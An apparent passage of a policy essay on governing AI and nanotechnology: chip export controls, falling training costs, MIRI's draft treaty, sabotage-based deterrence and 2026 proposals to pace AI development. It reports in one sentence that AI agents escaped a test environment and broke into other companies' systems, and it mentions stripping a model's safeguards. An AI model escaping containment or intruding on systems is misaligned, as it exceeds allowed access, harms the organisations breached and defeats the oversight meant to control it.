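Compressing the model further would be difficult because K3's 2.8 trillion weights already take up only about 4.5 bits each, compared with the 16 bits developers commonly use during training. A user could keep most of the weights in ordinary memory or on a disk, but the model would run much more slowly.

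At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, 16 chips would cost $480,000. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a medium-sized company, a university or a successful ransomware gang could. No customs service could expect to notice 16 chips among the millions that companies ship each year.

An individual could also rent the chips. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips would cost $48 an hour, which many people could afford for a day or two. The hardware still gives the authorities some control, because the company that owns the chips can ask who the customer is, keep records and close the account. But this depends on the company's willingness to act, and it usually has no reason to ask which model its customers are running.

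Sastry and colleagues warn that, unlike general-purpose models, specialised ones can have harmful abilities without much computing power. They still advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, because regulating it would mean monitoring huge numbers of harmless users.

### Old abilities need fewer chips each year

Training also gets cheaper, as researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes *C* operations to train today will take

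*C* ÷ *g*ʸ

operations after *y* years. With a threefold fall each year, a task that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years.

Published estimates of *g* vary widely. One from 2024, discussed in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), is 2.83. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one with less computing power, and found that the computing power needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper had few models to compare and calls this method "quite unreliable". The table shows how much the choice of *g* matters. It assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves in practice.

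| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Operations needed after three years | Chips for a 100-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 2.83 times | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 29 |

A government that tracks chips might notice someone buying 1,100 of them, but would be unlikely to notice someone buying 29. The computing power required can't keep falling 400-fold a year, because after three years it would be roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

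Algorithmic progress may also help small developers less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save much more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. If this is right, a developer with 100 chips can't assume that the average rate of progress applies to them. It also suggests that limiting computing power would slow measured progress, since much of that progress came from developers training larger models.

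Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that limits on chips would do little to stop researchers from developing new training methods. He listed 36 improvements in training that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3, and estimated how much computing power it took to develop each. Half could have been developed even if nobody had more than eight H100 chips. Researchers can work out a method on a few chips even when its full benefit appears only on many thousands, so a limit on chips would mostly delay the use of new methods.

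The cost of training may not matter to someone who only wants an ability that existing models already have, because they can download a finished model. Running one is also getting cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford's finding that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

### Who gains when AI becomes cheaper

Greater efficiency helps the developers with the most chips as well as those with few. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish an access effect, in which more people can afford a given ability, from a performance effect, in which everyone can get a better model from the chips they already have. The biggest spenders therefore reach each new ability first, and by the time smaller developers reach it, the leaders have advanced further.

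If one developer has *r* times as much computing power as another, and efficiency is the only thing that changes, the smaller one will catch up with the larger one's present abilities after

ln *r* ÷ ln *g*

years. The American share of computing power in Epoch's figures was about five times the Chinese share. That would put China some 18 months behind if efficiency improved threefold a year, or eight months behind if it improved tenfold.

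The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, were about four to seven months behind in hacking. Comparing this lag with national chip totals is rough, because a country's total is a poor guide to how many chips one company can use for one model. But distillation, published research and smuggled or rented chips all help a developer catch up faster than one would expect from its own supply of chips.

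Chip controls can therefore lengthen the head start but not make it permanent. Because of the performance effect, governments can also usually learn about a new danger early by watching only a few large developers. This monitoring would fail if someone found a method that gave a small developer an ability the large ones didn't have.

### Lost sales, Chinese chips and American power

Nvidia loses sales when its customers can't get licences, and some of those customers buy from its competitors. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls may help Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip makers in a way that subsidies never could. Other companies lose business too. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule.

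The size of the loss depends on what China would do without the controls. Tang and Tran's finding suggests that its government wants domestic chips whether or not Nvidia can sell there, so lifting the controls might win back sales for only a few years. But those sales would give Chinese developers better chips in the meantime.

How soon China can replace Nvidia's chips depends partly on its access to ASML's machines, whose export to China is also restricted. Sastry and colleagues note that manufacturers might make advanced chips without these machines, but much less efficiently. Developers can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if they have enough electricity. If Chinese factories eventually meet the country's needs, the United States will lose this means of control over China. It could also lose control elsewhere, because Chinese companies could sell anyone chips that lack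 location checks.

Location checks also raise fears of surveillance. Nvidia has said that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A timing check needs none of these, but customers abroad may doubt that. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about possible backdoors in the H20. Hoefer warns in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking could create new security weaknesses and would be expensive for American companies. Hoefer prefers better checks on customers, resellers and cloud services, and more cooperation with allies. Those measures would help, but the Super Micro case suggests that paperwork and visits can fail when a seller's own staff are involved.

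Controlling chips also gives power to whoever does it, which Sastry and colleagues list among the main risks. They recommend that governments review the controls regularly and give people fair ways to challenge decisions. Gomes cites a study that found only 30 countries with public cloud data centres that offered GPUs. The other countries already depend on foreign companies, and Gomes expects that restricting their access without offering a supervised alternative would push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers.

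The US chip export tiers of January 2025 left Poland and Switzerland out of the group of 18 favoured allies, though neither was likely to supply terrorists. When Washington limits how many chips a country can buy, that country has a reason to want Chinese ones. Similarly, a country that depended on another's nanofactories would have a reason to build its own.

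## Bans, treaties and worldwide monitoring

When one country restricts a technology, buyers can look for a seller in another. A worldwide restriction would remove that option. Proposals for such restrictions on nanotechnology and AI range from permanently halting some kinds of research to waiting two or three months between AI models.

### Joy's relinquishment and Reynolds's reply

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for a halt in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, and that their products might copy themselves. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic response, meaning that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain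 kinds of knowledge.

Joy modeled his proposal on the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons and on the treaties of 1972 and 1993 that banned biological and chemical weapons. Inspectors would have to check computer networks as well as laboratories, and scientists would adopt a code of conduct and report violations. Joy admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy. He also said that checking compliance is hardest where forbidden work looks like legitimate work. That is a serious problem for his proposal, because he thought the military and commercial uses of these technologies could not be clearly separated.

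The biological weapons treaty is a poor precedent. It has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme for nearly twenty years. The chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

Reynolds (2003) replied in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* that a ban on nanotechnology could not work. A narrow ban on molecular assemblers would leave most of the research legal and drive only the final stages underground. A broad ban would cover much of chip-making and biotechnology, and many harmless projects would have to wait for official approval. Inspectors would have little to look for, since researchers work with computers and scanning microscopes that they often build themselves. Above all, Reynolds thought a ban had to be perfect. If it stopped 99.999% of the research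 but missed a few projects in hostile states, those states would have the technology to themselves and nobody else could defend against it.

Eric Drexler had already tried relinquishment on his own. According to Reynolds, he first kept quiet about nanotechnology because he feared its dangers, but then realised that others could think of it too. He later learned that the physicist Richard Feynman had suggested the basic idea decades earlier.

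Reynolds is probably right that early research is easy to hide, but the later stages may not be. In his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland expected a serious project to cost billions of dollars and thought it foolish to imagine that a small team could succeed soon. A hostile state working alone would also lack the published results that normally speed research up. An imperfect ban might therefore still delay development, though by less each year, because Gubrud expected the cost to fall steeply for those who started later.

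### Arms races and active shields

Gubrud worried more about governments than about hidden laboratories. Suppose two countries have equally good self-copying factories, and one starts building up its forces a time *d* before the other. If a factory takes time *T* to copy itself, the first country will have

2^(*d*/*T*)

times as many factories as the second. Gubrud thought *T* might be as short as 15 minutes, in which case an hour's hesitation would leave a country outnumbered 16 to one. If a factory copied itself once a day, a four-day delay would have the same effect. The ratio would shrink once the leader ran short of power or raw material, but the leader might attack before then. Each government would have a reason to start first even if neither wanted a war.

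Gubrud therefore wanted inspectors to look for large stocks of weapons and the facilities for producing them. Each country would let its treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on its territory. Inspections could work even after everyone had the design for a nanofactory, because thousands of tonnes of weapons are much harder to hide than a file. But inspectors would miss a small group that made a few kilograms of tiny weapons. Gubrud also expected a weak agreement to collapse in a serious crisis, so he wanted governments to agree on a strong one in peacetime, when the public worries least about war.

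Peterson, Miller and Duettmann conclude in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) that finding a small group of weapons makers would require roughly the monitoring of a pervasive surveillance state, since a few people in a small laboratory could do the work on machines with many innocent uses. They point out that the illegal drug trade survives despite decades of policing, and that weapons makers could use the same smuggling routes and hidden money.

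Peterson and colleagues describe three ways to watch people. A government can watch its citizens, which tends to lead to abuse. Citizens can also watch the government, which might check the abuse but would destroy privacy. They prefer a third option, an automated network that reveals nothing to any human unless an event meets criteria agreed in advance. Their example is ThinThread, a system developed at the US National Security Agency that kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections. ThinThread shows that such a system is possible, but also that its owner can easily drop the safeguards.

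Peterson and colleagues think defending against attacks would be easier than preventing every attempt. They would use monitoring of this kind in Drexler's "active shield", a network of devices that would detect hostile nanomachines and physically stop them. The devices would also watch each other and disable any that malfunctioned. Anyone could inspect the design, and several countries would switch on the shield at the same time so that none had to trust another to go first.

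Engineers could design much of this shield before anyone could build it, because they can simulate molecular machines long before they can make them. But rivals could use that time to design weapons, and whoever could build them first might attack before the shield was ready. Peterson and colleagues say they "see no simple answer" to this problem.

Joy had objected that a shield might attack the natural world, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. Having the devices watch each other partly answers this, since a healthy device could stop a faulty one, but it would not help if they all ran the same flawed software. Somebody would also have to decide what counted as hostile, and that decision would bind everyone because the shield would effectively have a monopoly on force.

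### Bostrom's vulnerable world

There might be no defence against some technologies. The futurist Jamais Cascio, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology*, leaned towards open access to molecular manufacturing but conceded that humanity "wouldn't last long" if many people knew how to destroy the planet by pressing a button.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn and being unable to put any back. Most have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagined that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Police can't watch everyone, countries often fail to cooperate, and among billions of people a few would use such a weapon whatever happened to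 them. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless those conditions change. Bostrom left open whether this is true, but thought nobody should be confident that it is false.

A simple calculation shows where the price comes from. If *N* people are able to cause a catastrophe, a fraction *w* of them try in any year, and the authorities stop a fraction *s* of the attempts, the expected number of catastrophes a year is

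*N* × *w* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose ten million people have the ability to cause a catastrophe and one in a million of them tries each year. The authorities would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to limit catastrophes to one a century. If only a thousand people had that ability, there would be one attempt every thousand years, and the authorities could meet that target without surveillance.

In Bostrom's illustration of near-perfect policing, everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would look for signs of forbidden activity, and officers would check anything suspicious and intervene. The system would still work after a dangerous design had become public. It would also give whoever ran it the means to crush any opposition, perhaps permanently. Bostrom acknowledged this danger and warned that building such a system is risky even if nobody intends to switch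 it on.

The argument is most persuasive for a technology that requires no scarce inputs. Controls on fissile material or DNA machines keep *N* small, so governments can watch a few thousand sites instead of several billion people. Anyone who thinks a black ball is likely therefore has a strong reason to protect these inputs while they are still scarce.

### Four proposals for AI

Training a leading AI model still takes thousands of chips, so most proposals to restrict AI involve monitoring data centres rather than whole populations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on major powers threatening each other with sabotage, and on controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. In November 2026 Dario Amodei,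 who runs Anthropic, proposed American legislation to slow AI development, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact.

| Proposal | What someone would count or check | Who would do it | How to cheat | Effect once weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Chips, and operations used in training | A joint technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors | Hide chips, or find ways to train with fewer | Restricts large-scale retraining, but not ordinary use |
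| Sabotage and nonproliferation | Rivals' AI projects, and chip shipments | Each country's spies and customs officers | Hide a project or spread it across many sites | Can stop the next project, but can't remove copies |
| Amodei's plan | Risks of new models, and time before they help build others | The government, and evaluators inside companies | Use a model early, or understate its abilities | None on existing copies |
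| Manchester Compact | Disclosed risks and incidents | Independent checkers, still unnamed | Leave incidents unreported | Could warn people of harm, but not undo the release |

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce it, so the agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations instead. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took a similar approach.

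Anyone could do a training run of up to 10²² operations without telling anybody. For a larger run, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the computation DeepSeek used to train V3, would be illegal except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

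To enforce these limits, countries would move every set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. They would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. If each H100 did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them, the largest set left unmonitored, would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

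That margin would disappear if training kept getting more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. 16 H100s could do that in about three weeks. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

Research would be harder to police than chips. Scher and colleagues expect interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers to help, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors who found an unapproved method in a training run would also have evidence of illegal research. But half of the training methods Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s to develop, a number the rules would allow without monitoring.

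Hidden chips are another weakness. SemiAnalysis's estimate of restricted Nvidia hardware in China implies roughly 1.2 million chips. If inspectors found 99% of them, the remaining 12,000 could carry out an illegal run of 10²⁴ operations in two and a half days, or one of 10²⁶ in about eight months. A site with 12,000 chips would draw about 15 megawatts. Intelligence agencies might find it through its power use, but they would have to do so within days to stop the smaller run.

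### What the treaty could do about public models

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. Their treaty would ban further training of existing models beyond 10²³ operations, which might prevent anyone from making an old model much more capable. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. The *Financial Times* removed a Meta model's safeguards in less than ten minutes. Ten minutes on one H100 amounts to about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 1/400,000 of the treaty's limit.

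The limit on chips would do more, at least for the largest models. The treaty would also require monitoring of any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, so nobody could legally hold the whole model in the memory of AI chips outside a declared facility. People could still run smaller models, or run K3 slowly from a disk.

The plan assumes that governments act before anyone has trained a model that is catastrophically dangerous to run. Once such a model exists, Scher and colleagues say, governments would have to control running models as well as training them, which would be more invasive. Governments may still have time to act on superintelligence, but they may be too late for hacking, since anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in British tests.

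### Two governments in charge

At first, only the United States and China would sit on the treaty's governing council, and each could veto any decision. These two governments would therefore decide how much AI everyone else could develop, and their inspectors would know where the chips were and who did the research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest keeping the powers narrow and making their use more transparent.

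This reply should persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. People who doubt that it is close would be accepting a definite loss of freedom to prevent one that might never happen. The restrictions could also last for decades, because Scher and colleagues would lift them only once researchers had a long record of making AI safe.

A treaty that only some countries joined would have limited effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps two years. They propose denying non-members advanced chips and imposing sanctions if necessary. Only a few companies supply the chips, so these measures have a better chance of working than they would against software.

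As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility developing superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says they would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the damage and stop when the dangerous work stopped. Even under these rules, bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would be dangerous. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and any of them might also refuse to join this one.

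A member could also leave the treaty after giving a year's notice, during which the others could try to remove its ability to build superintelligence. But a government in a hurry might ignore the notice period, and since the treaty would leave existing chips in use, it could start training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay it by a decade or more, but people would lose many useful AI services. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, and they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will even for this milder version.

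### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think major powers can restrain each other without such a treaty. If one country tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control of the system. They therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run or, in an extreme case, by attacking the data centre. If every government expects this, none should try to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists.

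To keep it stable, governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would also build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happened inside. These measures resemble parts of MIRI's treaty, but they don't require countries to agree on a limit.

One weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, while a government would have to judge an unfinished AI project from outside. An ordinary commercial model might look like a bid for dominance, and a real bid might depend on a new training method that satellites couldn't detect. Mistaken sabotage, if covert, would do less harm than mistaken bombing. But the threat of sabotage deters rivals only if they believe something worse could follow, and a country that feared an attack might strike first.

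Force can also make later monitoring harder. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, inspectors left the country and lost track of its enriched uranium. An AI model's weights are much easier to move than uranium. An attack on a data centre could stop a training run, but a developer that had saved a copy of the weights elsewhere could resume training on other chips.

### The slower-pace proposals of 2026

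AI companies themselves began asking for ways to slow down in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. By then its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies.

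A week later, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures. Requesting tools is easier than promising to use them, but without them no company could check that its competitors had slowed down.

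In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down. Monitoring can change that. If *q* is the probability of catching a cheat in time, *G* is what a successful cheat gains and *L* is the penalty, cheating does not pay when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *G*

If the gain from cheating is ten times the penalty, monitors have to catch more than 91% of cheats to deter it. A company that expected to win the whole AI market would be very hard to deter with a fine.

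Amodei complained in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI advances much faster than political institutions can act. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law requiring risk assessments and outside tests, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

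Two 90-day waits would total six months, about the length of the American lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated. If Chinese developers did not wait, they might catch up after two American models had been delayed. The lead might shrink more slowly, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have to wait longer for new ones to copy.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's December article *AI leaders beg*. The charge is plausible for the tests and assessments, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small one. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which would hurt the leading companies most.

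Britain hopes to bring other countries into the Manchester Compact when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The government has set no limit on training and no penalty for breaking the agreement. That may make it easier for countries to join, but a government that hid an incident would risk little more than embarrassment.

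None of these proposals to slow AI development would recall a published model. Willison notes that Anthropic said in July it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", though it wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Amodei's proposed power to block training could prevent a dangerous American model from being built and then published. The law would not apply to Moonshot, which trains its models in China, unless China adopted a similar one.
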